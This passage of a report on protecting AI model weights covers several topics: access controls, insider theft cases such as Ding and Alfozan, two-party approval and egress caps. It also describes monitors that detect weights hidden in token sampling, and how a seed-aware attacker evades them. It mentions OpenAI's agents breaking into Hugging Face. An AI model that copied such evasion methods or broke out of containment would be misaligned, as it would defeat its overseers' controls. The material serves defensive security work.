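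- run a set of prompts and return the answers;
- fine-tune the model on a dataset and keep the new weights inside the service;
- return measurements of the model's internal activity, up to a size limit.

The service could also require each request to include a ticket that names the researcher, as Google's services do for users' data.

Fixed operations would cover much everyday work, but researchers who want to try a new training method or change the model's architecture have to run their own code on the weights. That code could run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that has no outside connection and releases only small results. Google warns that sandboxing can reduce efficiency by a double-digit percentage, depending on the program and the type of sandbox. A loss of that size would be very expensive on a large AI cluster, though Google's figure is not specific to AI work.

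A sandbox also has to limit what comes out. Code that can read the weights can disguise pieces of them as ordinary results, so a researcher who could export unlimited results could eventually export the model.

### OpenAI's repository and internal tools

OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, people familiar with the company told Reuters. Anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's complexity may have deterred some intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material, according to NDTV, which carried the Reuters report.

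Like OpenAI, Google uses a single repository, which it values because every change passes through the same review. The problem at OpenAI was that so many people could read so much of the repository. Code review doesn't limit who can read the code, and a thief who can study the code that loads and serves a model has a much better idea of where to attack.

OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. This would reduce the damage from one stolen account, but outsiders can't check how the company divides the work.

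Three people also told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes where researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified these tools, and nobody consistently tested the changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now conducts regular reviews.

These accounts do not show that the changes went in without a colleague's approval. A colleague can approve a change because it works and never consider how someone might abuse it. Google's chain can prove that a second engineer approved some code, but it also cannot prove that the engineer understood the risk. Sandboxes deserve extra attention because they exist to contain programs that might misbehave.

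In August 2026, a senior OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a security sprint that involved more than 250 people and covered more than 100 service areas. Participants closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, so at least that many had been open.

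The sprint also revealed that some fixes had gone into the code but had not yet reached all of the servers. Even a reviewed fix doesn't protect a server until it is running there, which is one reason to track exactly which version each server runs.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, writes in *The Defender's Window* that the company's coding agent, Codex, checks code changes for vulnerabilities before release. He wants security designed so that a catastrophe can happen only if several independent controls fail at once. This is close to Google's thinking, but he does not say whether OpenAI's servers block code that no second person has approved.

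### Anthropic's change controls

Anthropic has published more about this part of its security, in its May 2025 report on the ASL-3 standard. Its build pipeline verifies signatures and follows SLSA, the framework that came out of Binary Authorization. Anthropic therefore seems to have adopted a version of Google's signed record of origin, though it does not say how strictly its servers require such a record.

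Repositories that contain model weights or security infrastructure have stricter rules. Some changes need additional reviews, every change needs a cryptographic signature, and named teams own the critical parts. The signature helps show whose key was used to submit a change, but it protects less if an attacker is already on the key owner's laptop and may be able to use the key.

Anthropic's rule that only approved programs may run does not replace Google's check on servers, because the rule applies to employees' devices.

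To avoid delays, Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. The company says the new measures did not significantly slow its engineers. If so, this is encouraging for other developers, but the extra reviews apply only to "some changes", and how encouraging the result is depends largely on which ones.

### AI agents as users of internal systems

Google designed these controls for people and services. People work slowly, and their managers can ask them what they were doing. Services work fast but mostly do what their reviewed code specifies. An AI agent can work as fast as a service, but its behaviour also depends on the instructions and documents it reads while running. Google's chain can confirm that an agent is running the approved program, but that is little help in predicting what the agent will do with its access.

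*Beyond Zero*, by two members of the security team at Google's parent company, Alphabet, makes a similar point about BeyondCorp, the system for staff access (Valente and Zalewski, 2026). They write that BeyondCorp assumed human users working at human speed, and that this is no longer enough. They worry in particular about agents that inherit all the permissions of the person they work for, since many people have more access than they need.

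In one example, an AI sales agent with permission to read sales reports tries to open a highly sensitive strategy document. The older system allows the request because both the agent and the employee who prompted it have valid identities and approved machines. It doesn't consider whether a salesperson who handles financial clients in the American Northeast has any reason to read company-wide strategy. At an AI developer, the document could just as easily be a file of model weights.

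Agents make too many requests for people to approve most of them. Valente and Zalewski write that Google's older infrastructure is strained by having to authorise tens of millions of machine-driven actions per second. If only one in a million needed a person's approval, people would still have to make dozens of decisions every second.

Agents also do a growing share of the work that the controls are supposed to check. In OpenAI's security sprint, agents wrote all of the fixes, and people reviewed the consequential ones. OpenAI later reversed only 0.53% of the fixes, so few seem to have caused obvious trouble, though subtle flaws could have gone unnoticed. Brockman says that AI also handles almost all of the company's security alerts before a person sees them.

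Code review, the first step in Google's chain, becomes harder when agents write code faster than people can read it. Reviewers then either delay the work or skim the code. Another model can help, but it may miss the same problems if it resembles the one that wrote the code. A developer could at least reserve human review for code that can reach the weights, where a mistake would do the most harm.

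Isolation cannot be taken for granted either, as the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents showed.

Giving each agent its own identity is a fairly simple improvement. Google Cloud announced this feature for its customers in April 2026, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* reported. A company can then give an agent fewer permissions than its user has and trace the agent's actions. The company still has to decide which permitted actions make sense.

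For that, Valente and Zalewski propose judging every action on every piece of data separately. Fixed rules set the minimum requirements. An AI system then evaluates the action based on what the user is working on, how sensitive the data is and what the agent has done recently. It can allow the action, refuse it or require more evidence, such as a touch of the user's security key or a manager's approval. The fixed rules matter because an AI system's decisions are difficult to verify in advance, and an attacker may be able to mislead it.

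Google's controls on agents are still at an early stage. *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) reports that the first internal prototypes and deployments have improved the detection of access abuse, but it gives no figures. Google's design for controlling software and administrators has been in use for more than a decade, and other developers can copy it, but they will have to work out much of the design for agents at the same time as Google does.

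## Controls on insiders

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied more than a thousand internal documents to his personal account over about a year. He had a valid login and a company laptop, so he did not need to fool a colleague or break into a server. He began copying the documents more than a decade after Google started rebuilding its security. His trial produced an unusually detailed public record of how an insider can steal from a leading AI developer.

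### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that lets its data centres train and run large AI models, so he had legitimate access to confidential material on the subject. According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), he began uploading files on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023.

He copied text and screenshots from internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those to a personal Google account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, or roughly 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They argued that 105 of them contained trade secrets.

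The documents covered Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on other companies' chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists these subjects and does not mention model weights.

Ding was also looking for work in China. The Wire China, a news site that followed the trial, reported that he had a call with the head of a Beijing startup in May 2022, the month of the first upload. The startup offered him a job as chief technology officer in June. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, and that November he told investors in Beijing that the company could replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform. He didn't tell Google about either company.

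### How Google missed it

According to the indictment, Google required two-factor logins, identified every device, logged file transfers and used software to look for suspicious ones. It also compared where employees swiped their badges with where they logged in.

Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that copying through Notes had removed details such as authors' names and folder locations. The monitoring software used those details to recognise internal documents. It also had to sort through about six million uploads and downloads a day. If each of Ding's documents counted as one event and the daily volume was similar at the time, his uploads were about one event in 1.7 million.

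While Ding was in China, an intern swiped his badge for him at the office, so his badge and laptop appeared to be in different countries. This mismatch should have been easier to detect, but according to The Wire China, Google failed to flag it. The intern testified that it was not uncommon for staff to swipe badges for each other after Google introduced its return-to-office policy.

Google noticed a new batch of 66 files in early December 2023. On 8 December an investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned Ding by video. Ding, who was actually in China, said he had no other job and was not looking for one, and he signed a statement that he had deleted all of Google's non-public information. Fuller then closed the case. Nobody had found the evidence of the earlier uploads that was already in Google's logs.

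In late December someone outside Google told the company about Ding's presentation in Beijing. Google suspended his access, went through his history and found the older uploads, the first of which was 19 months old. By then he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024. The FBI searched his home the day before the flight.

Google detected the theft of the last small batch but found the main theft only after the tip, so The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* is only partly right to credit Google with detecting the theft.

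### The verdict and the sentence

In March 2024, prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft. In February 2025, they raised the theft counts to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan*. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco found him guilty on all 14 counts.

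In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned Ding's convictions for spying for China. Those convictions required proof that Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit a foreign government, and Chhabria ruled that the evidence for this was insufficient for the period when Ding copied the files. At an earlier hearing he had said it was very hard to infer what Ding intended in April 2023 from what he did that September or October. Chhabria upheld the convictions for stealing trade secrets, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*.

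NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reported that Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to 12 months in prison less one day. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* gives the fine as $25,000, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives it as $2,500.

Ding has appealed his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*), and the Justice Department has appealed to reinstate the espionage counts. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

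The law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Ding's lawyers argued that Google hadn't, because more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). That argument should worry other AI developers. Prosecutors had claimed in the indictment that Google restricted the trade secrets to staff whose jobs related to them. The jury evidently thought Google's measures were reasonable, but its verdict doesn't establish how many people had access.

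### Whether Ding could have taken weights

The case is evidence of a weakness in Google's monitoring, but it is weaker evidence about the rest of its security model. Hardware keys and device checks could not have stopped Ding, because he logged in as himself on his own work laptop. Production lockdown protects live servers, but he took documents that Google let staff read. Nothing in the public record suggests that he could reach model weights or tried to.

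His method of pasting text into a notes app would also have been useless for copying weights. Even at one megabyte per page, the 14,000 pages would total 14 gigabytes, less than 1% of a two-terabyte model. Engineers routinely read documents on their laptops, so monitoring software can't reliably identify suspicious copying. But they rarely need a full set of weights on a laptop, so a developer can forbid storing them there.

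The mistakes in the investigation are more worrying because an AI developer could easily repeat them. When Google first caught Ding, it had the logs but did not check his full history, and it accepted his written assurance that he had deleted everything. If he had taken weights, even a much faster discovery could have been too late.

Another insider stole from Google before Ding did. In 2020 a judge sentenced Anthony Levandowski, a former engineer on Google's self-driving car project, to 18 months in prison for trade secret theft. The judge called it the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen, according to the US Department of Justice.

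### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's staff found a recording device hidden behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi software engineer at the company, and OpenAI fired him. He faces one charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison.

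Prosecutors allege that Alfozan planted the device on 28 September, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, but no court has yet tested their account. He allegedly wrapped the device in toilet paper and plugged it into the television. Information Age reported that he lacked clearance to be in the room, and that prosecutors say he had used AI chatbots to look up meeting rooms and executives' calendars.

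Prosecutors say security cameras recorded him returning to check the device on 5 October. The same day, OpenAI's security staff found a bag containing his wallet, identity documents and a second, similar device, according to RMF24's *Podsłuch w sercu OpenAI. Urządzenie ukryto za telewizorem*.

OpenAI said it had used its own models to understand the device and work out where it came from. It also said it then had "no indications" that he had inappropriately accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

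Two days is much faster than Google's 19 months. But Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* reported that prosecutors later alleged Alfozan's computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September, and that he had uploaded some to Dropbox. If the allegations are true, OpenAI found one device quickly but only after missing weeks of earlier recording.

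The alleged link to a state is also unproven. Prosecutors say that Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for an AI project. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that the Saudi consulate offered to pay his full bond. A magistrate judge decided on 19 October that he might flee and kept him in custody.

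Alfozan denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyers say he is close to becoming an American citizen and the electronic devices found in his home monitor things like water use and the cat's litter box. Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case, has questioned whether Alfozan should remain in custody without evidence for a more serious charge.

### A second person's approval

Both men had ordinary jobs and valid logins. To stop such people from taking weights, a developer needs controls that still work when an employee is dishonest. The most important is two-party authorization, which requires a second person to approve a sensitive action before it takes effect. If a researcher wants to copy a model to another cluster, it might work like this:

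1. The researcher submits a request that names the files, the destination and the reason.
2. Software sends the request to someone in a separate group. The researcher cannot approve it.
3. The approver checks the reason and signs the approval with their own hardware key.
4. The system makes that one copy, records both names and then withdraws the permission.

This would be hopeless for documents like those Ding copied, because engineers open too many of them. It is realistic for weights because a developer should need to copy them to new places fairly rarely.

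Two-party authorization works much better when few people have access. Suppose that each person with access has a 0.1% chance of being willing to steal the weights or of giving in to pressure. For *n* people, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, as in Google's outage calculation. The chance that at least two would do so is

1 − 0.999ⁿ − *n* × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹.

| People with access | At least one potential thief | At least two |
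|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.46% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% |

If each person with access to the weights has an independent 0.1% chance of being willing to steal them, cutting the access list from 1,000 people to 20 makes it about 32 times less likely that the list includes at least one would-be thief, and more than 1,000 times less likely that it includes at least two. The 0.1% is invented, but the pattern does not depend much on the exact figure as long as it is small.

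The calculation depends on people turning dishonest independently, but a state can deliberately recruit two people. US prosecutors charged two Twitter employees with acting as agents of Saudi Arabia, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*. One received a 42-month sentence, according to the department's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*, though his appeal later reached the Supreme Court. A state with two such recruits at an AI developer could have one request the weights and the other approve the request.

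A developer can make collusion harder by choosing the approver at random. If two of the 20 people on the list are working together, a request from one has a 1 in 19 chance of going to the other. The rest of the time, an honest colleague sees it and may ask questions. The pair could still wait for a plausible reason to make the request, and random selection helps less if colleagues approve almost everything.

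Administrators who run the approval system are harder to guard against because they might be able to add a fake approver, change group memberships or switch off the logs. A foreign state might coerce such a person by threatening their family, and to colleagues they would look like a trusted administrator doing routine work.

The best defense is to require approval for changes to the approval system itself. Someone outside the administrator's team should approve any change to the list of approvers, and the logs should go to a system that the administrator cannot edit. Emergency access needs the same protection. These controls don't stop two administrators who work together, but an attacker would have to find and control both.

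### Compartments, vetting and monitoring

Two-party authorization protects specific actions. Developers also use broader controls, such as limiting what people know, screening job candidates and monitoring for strange behaviour.

Compartments divide information by project, so people working on one model can't read about another. AI companies often call this "tenting". Vetting means checking people's identity, employment history and outside interests before they get sensitive access, and ideally again later. Behaviour monitoring means watching for unusual activity, such as an employee suddenly downloading hundreds of files or logging in from an unexpected country.

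| Control | What it mainly stops | How two colluding insiders defeat it | How a coerced administrator defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party authorization | One person acting alone | One requests and the other approves | Adds a false approver or uses emergency access |
| Short access list | Theft by most employees | Both get onto the list | Adds a name |
| Compartments | Reading about other teams' projects | Each steals from their own project | Uses access that covers several projects |
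| Vetting | False identities and known conflicts of interest | Both pass before anyone recruits them | Passes before anyone applies pressure |
| Behaviour monitoring | Unusual copying, if someone investigates | Both keep their activity close to normal | Changes the alerts or deletes the logs |

Compartments might have greatly reduced what Ding could take, especially if the defence was right about the 160,000 people. But they work only if they are enforced. OpenAI apparently did not allow Alfozan in the executive conference room, but he allegedly got in and planted a device.

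Vetting can fail because people change after they are hired. Ding began talking to a recruiter in China more than a year after Google hired him, and he made his first upload three years after he started. A background check in 2019 could not have found a plan he probably didn't have yet. Later checks on outside work might have found one of his two companies, although he was willing to lie about them.

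Senior employees can't be assumed trustworthy either. According to US authorities, Peter Williams, an Australian who had been general manager at an American defence contractor, sold software exploits to a Russian broker. The National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* reports that the exploits were meant only for the United States and some of its allies. He had presumably faced more scrutiny than most AI researchers do.

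Monitoring is useful mainly if the company acts on what it finds. Google could have improved its chances in Ding's case with a simple rule that whenever staff find an employee's unauthorised upload, they check everything else that employee has uploaded. An alert can still come too late, so developers also cap outgoing data.

### What the AI developers have adopted

Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo to OpenAI is the best-known warning about these problems from inside an AI company. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had called the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to protect weights and key research secrets from foreign states. OpenAI disputed his description of its security.

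OpenAI has since tightened its controls. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had introduced tenting, which required staff working on its o1 model to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared office space. It also used fingerprint scans to control entry to some rooms. These measures address the problem in Aschenbrenner's memo, but the Alfozan case, if prosecutors are right, suggests that the company did not apply them thoroughly enough.

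Anthropic said in May 2025 that it required two-party authorization for access to model weights. This is probably the most relevant insider control any of these companies has announced, although the ASL-3 standard it belongs to does not cover the threat from sophisticated insiders or those working for a state. The company has not published how many people can approve requests or how often they refuse.

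Anthropic has also warned investors about job applicants who use false identities. American prosecutors have described how North Korean IT workers used stolen identities to get remote jobs at hundreds of companies. An in-person interview and a careful identity check should stop many of these applicants, but they would not have stopped Ding, who used his own name.

Meta has said less about how it protects its weights. For years it let anyone download the weights of its Llama models, so it had less reason to guard them after release. In early 2025 it said it had fired about 20 employees for leaking confidential information. The firings may deter other leakers, but they do not prevent a determined thief from copying a file.

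AI developers have reportedly hired people from intelligence agencies too, and in 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of America's National Security Agency, to its board. People with that background know how states recruit and pressure insiders, which most technology companies have had little reason to learn. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much influence these people have when security measures would slow research.

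### Why research ideas are harder to contain

All of these controls protect weights better than they protect know-how, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "algorithmic insights" in their July 2026 report for RAND. An insider can reveal which training method worked in a single sentence of conversation, and neither two-person approval nor a cap on data transfers can prevent that.

Alfozan's alleged recordings show how stealing research secrets differs from stealing weights. A microphone in a conference room can't copy a weight file, but it could record executives discussing which research direction has succeeded.

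In 2022, the head of the Beijing startup asked Ding whether Google's internal documents were confidential. Ding replied that the documents were, but that "knowledge is not" once someone leaves the job. Legally, however, a trade secret can remain a trade secret after someone memorises it, although a company will struggle to prove what a former employee remembers and uses. California also refuses to enforce most contracts that stop people from joining a competitor, so researchers can move between rival AI companies and take their experience with them.

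However, know-how is harder to use than weights. A recruiter told Ding that one Chinese company worried Google's engineers might not adapt well elsewhere because Google's systems were so specialised. An investor later turned down Ding's startup because the pitch did not explain enough of the technical details. A defence expert testified that nobody could plausibly rebuild Google's system from the 105 documents. He was Ding's witness, but the investor's reaction also suggests that the know-how was hard to use.

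A developer should therefore put its strictest controls around the weights and accept that some ideas will leak. Compartments still make sense for the few insights that would give a competitor or a state a large advantage. Trying to hide everything would slow down the developer's researchers and probably still fail.

### Objections from researchers and foreign-born staff

Researchers have good reasons to dislike compartments. People working on one model often solve problems that are delaying another, and they can't help if they don't know the problem exists. Teams may repeat each other's failed experiments. Some researchers will also leave for a company that lets them talk more freely, taking their knowledge with them.

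This objection is much stronger for ideas than for weights. A researcher can discuss a model with the whole company without being able to copy its weights. Developers can therefore tightly restrict access to weights while reducing open discussion only modestly, provided that researchers have another way to run their experiments.

Secrecy can also hide safety problems. According to Information Age, OpenAI recently fired three AI researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which reports suggested they had shared with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said his security memo was part of the reason, but the company denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. Outsiders cannot easily judge such disputes, but staff who see them may become less willing to report a danger. A company that restricts information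 needs a safe way for employees to raise concerns with someone who has the authority to investigate.

The fairness objection concerns who comes under suspicion. In 2018 the US government started the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage. It led to prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin, most of which failed, and the Biden administration ended it in 2022. In one case, a judge acquitted Professor Anming Hu on every charge (LexisNexis, *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted*, 2021).

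Ding's case raised the same concern, despite much stronger evidence. According to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, Chhabria said in 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country. Law360 also reported that he later rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI's human resources staff had told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage. This is his account of a private conversation, but it shows how easily a discussion about foreign states can turn into one about colleagues.

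Nationality is a poor way to identify insider threats, even though foreign states do put pressure on people through relatives at home. Screening by nationality would wrongly cast suspicion on much of the AI workforce, and it would miss someone like Williams, an Australian accused of selling to a Russian buyer. Companies that treat foreign-born researchers as suspects may also push them towards competitors, possibly in the countries the companies are worried about.

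Rules based on access are fairer, and probably safer, than rules based on where employees were born. Everyone who can reach the weights should face the same checks and need the same second approval to release them. The second approval also protects employees whom a foreign state might threaten, because someone who can't release the weights alone is less useful to blackmail. The company should make it easy for employees to report a threat without losing their jobs.

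## Limits on data leaving the system

A thief who gets past every access control still has to move the weights to a machine outside the developer's reach. Developers can make this step slow and easy to notice with egress limits, which are caps and approval requirements for data leaving the systems that hold the weights.

Limits on outgoing data would have done little to protect most of what Google was guarding after Aurora, because email has to leave a company all day and engineers routinely copy source code to work on it.

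Model weights are very large and rarely need to leave the developer's systems. Customers receive only a model's answers, so a developer can treat almost any large outbound transfer as suspicious.

The large size of model weights makes them harder to steal only if a system is in place to detect or stop the transfer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, which is as much data as some large models contain.

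### What Anthropic and OpenAI have announced

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as part of its ASL-3 standard. These controls restrict the flow of data out of the environments that store the weights, and security systems can block traffic when its volume looks unusual. Anthropic said many of its new measures followed practices at other security-conscious organisations, but it called this one "a more unique, experimental control". The closest equivalent in Google's published design is the limit its proxies can place on how fast someone reads user data.

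These limits were preliminary. Anthropic expected that they would eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to steal weights before anyone noticed, even for an attacker who had otherwise compromised its systems, but it did not claim to have reached that point. The work had already been useful, though, because the company had to find out how data was leaving its systems.

By February 2026, Anthropic no longer described its limits on outbound data as "preliminary". In its risk report that month, it claimed only that they made the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. The company also blocks staff and software from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter. It has sensibly not published the actual limits, which could help a thief, but without them outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take.

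The strictest limit on outgoing data is an isolated network with no outside connection. In May 2025, Anthropic thought it might eventually need one for its weights. A year later, it wrote in its safety roadmap that it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. In October 2026, it reported that it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its staff down. It also said it planned to run some models for users in isolated environments "in the near future". It had put less work into the matching physical security.

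According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying*, which summarised a Financial Times story, OpenAI keeps internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approves internet access. This limits which connections exist, but an attacker could misuse an approved one, so a developer also needs a bandwidth cap to limit how much data can leave through it.

OpenAI said its changes were part of a broader investment in security, not a response to a specific incident. It is unclear how widely the company applies the rule. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 must have found some route out of OpenAI's systems, approved or not.

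### How long a transfer takes

The figures here are illustrative. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each is one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Over a connection that carries one gigabit per second, the transfer takes

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds,

or about 2.2 hours. Slower connections lengthen this in proportion, and compression shortens it.

| Speed of the connection | One terabyte | After fourfold compression |
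|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |

A thief may be able to compress the weights much more than this. Brown, Rivera and colleagues claim in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) that a thief willing to retrain the model afterwards can compress it 16-fold to 100-fold with little loss. They start from two bytes per parameter and the example above starts from one, so their 16-fold compression is only eightfold here. That would cut the 93 days to about 12.

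The evidence comes from small models. One with 1.5 billion parameters lost less than two percentage points on a standard knowledge test after roughly 16-fold compression. One with 7 billion parameters lost about nine points after roughly sevenfold compression, although Brown and colleagues retrained it much less. They think bigger models may be easier to compress, but they did not run full tests on the largest ones. A developer should probably assume that a thief can compress the weights more than fourfold, but should not treat 100-fold compression as established.

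A slow transfer is only useful if someone notices it. Brown and colleagues use a simple model in which the defender has the same chance *p* of detecting the theft each day. A thief who needs *T* days then succeeds with probability

(1 − *p*)ᵀ.

If *p*, the daily chance of detection, is 1%, a thief who needs 93 days succeeds 39% of the time, and one who needs 23 days succeeds 79% of the time. If better monitoring raises *p* to 5%, those chances fall to under 1% and about 31%. The calculation ignores that a faster transfer is easier to spot, but it shows why caps and monitoring work much better together. Google took 19 months to find Ding's first upload, and if detection took that long, even a cap of one megabit per second would not prevent the theft.

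### Why one cap on all traffic fails

A developer can't limit a popular service to one megabit per second. A service that sent customers a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, would send four terabytes of text daily, four times the size of the one-terabyte model.

The service would need an average of about 370 megabits per second to deliver its answers. If outgoing traffic were capped at that level, a thief using all of that capacity could copy the model in six hours. A thief who added only 1% to the normal traffic would move 40 gigabytes a day and have the whole model in 25 days, and customer demand can easily vary by more than 1%.

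The developer therefore has to limit each channel separately:

- Answers can leave only as text addressed to a customer, at a rate that matches the number of tokens the model has produced.
- Logs and monitoring data get a small fixed allowance.
- Software updates need almost no outbound capacity, since nearly all of the data comes in.
- Transfers of weights between the developer's own sites stay blocked until two people approve a particular file and destination.

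The channel that delivers new models to the servers that run them needs particular care. It has to let terabytes through quickly, and an attacker might try to redirect a transfer or disguise a theft as one. The equipment that enforces the limits should also be separate from the servers it monitors, so that an attacker who controls a server can't turn off its limit.

Limiting how much each server can send also helps. If 1,000 servers share the four terabytes equally, each can send only four gigabytes a day. A thief who controls one of them would need 250 days to move the model, even if that server sent nothing else. A thief who controls all 1,000 would again need only six hours. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone can respond.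 A thief could plausibly control many servers at once because servers that do the same job usually run the same software, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all of them.

Images, speech and video make the problem much worse because they need far more data than text. Brown and colleagues estimate that a user who generates half an hour of video a day, along with some images and speech, receives almost 40,000 times as much data as one who only reads text. They suggest keeping the language model on servers that are physically separate from those that produce and send the final media, so that the connection out of the language model's servers can stay small.

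### Checking the answers

Even if only text can leave the system, the text might carry hidden pieces of the weights. To write each token, a language model scores many possible tokens, and the server's software picks one partly at random. Often several would work equally well, so an attacker who controls the server could encode data in the choice among them. The answers would still read normally, and the attacker would collect them through ordinary customer accounts.

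Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, propose to detect this by running the model again on a trusted server. The random choices come from a number called a seed, and anyone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can work out which token the server should have picked. In one common method, it is

*Y*\* = argmaxᵢ (*ℓ*ᵢ / *T* + *g*ᵢ).

Here *ℓ*ᵢ is the model's score for token *i*, *T* sets how random the output is, and *g*ᵢ is a random number generated from the seed for that token. The token with the highest total should appear in the answer. If a different token appears, the server may have tampered with the choice.

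The trusted server already has the finished answer, so it can check all the tokens at once instead of generating them one by one. Rinberg and colleagues say this kind of processing is typically three to ten times faster than generating text.

Uncompromised servers also produce mismatches, because small rounding differences between chips can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. The method therefore has to check whether rounding could plausibly explain each mismatch. In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, it limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the output, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that this limit would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200 days.

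That estimate assumes about one terabyte of traffic a day. On the larger service in the example above, 0.5% of traffic is 20 gigabytes a day, enough to steal the model in 50 days. But the thief would have to control all of the servers and read the answers sent to every customer. If the thief's accounts received only one answer in a thousand, the theft would take more than a century.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, deal with a patient attacker who leaves too little evidence in any single answer. Warr, the Anthropic employee who worked on the earlier paper, is also an author of this one. They first measure how often honest answers contain a suspicious mismatch. The monitor then starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by

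1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*).

*A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise. *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one. *λ* is chosen using only earlier answers and controls how strongly the score changes with each new one. The score rises if suspicious mismatches keep occurring more often than *q*. The monitor runs seven versions with different definitions of "suspicious" and raises an alarm when their average score reaches 200.

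This method can run forever without the chance of a false alarm rising above a fixed limit. If the traffic is honest and the initial measurements were right, the chance that the score ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%. Allowing another 0.5% for bad luck in those measurements raises the limit to 1%. The guarantee holds only while the model, its software and the mix of customers' questions stay the same, so a developer would have to recalibrate the monitor often.

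Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues simulated attacks on four models. The monitor caught an attacker who did not know the seed in all 1,000 runs for each model, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. A simple alarm based on the 2025 method missed that attacker every time and went off in every honest run. The earlier paper gave no rule for combining evidence across answers, so Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues had to supply one, and the comparison is partly a test of their rule.

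An attacker who knows the seed is harder to catch, because the hidden data can look like ordinary rounding errors. On one model, the monitor detected none of these attacks within 250 answers. The fastest attack leaked about 0.03 bits per token. If the system produced a trillion tokens a day, an attacker who could read every answer would need about 260 days to collect one terabyte. That might be slow enough to protect the weights, but a 256-bit encryption key could leak in fewer than 9,000 tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such checks "can limit the exfiltration channel but cannot remove it".

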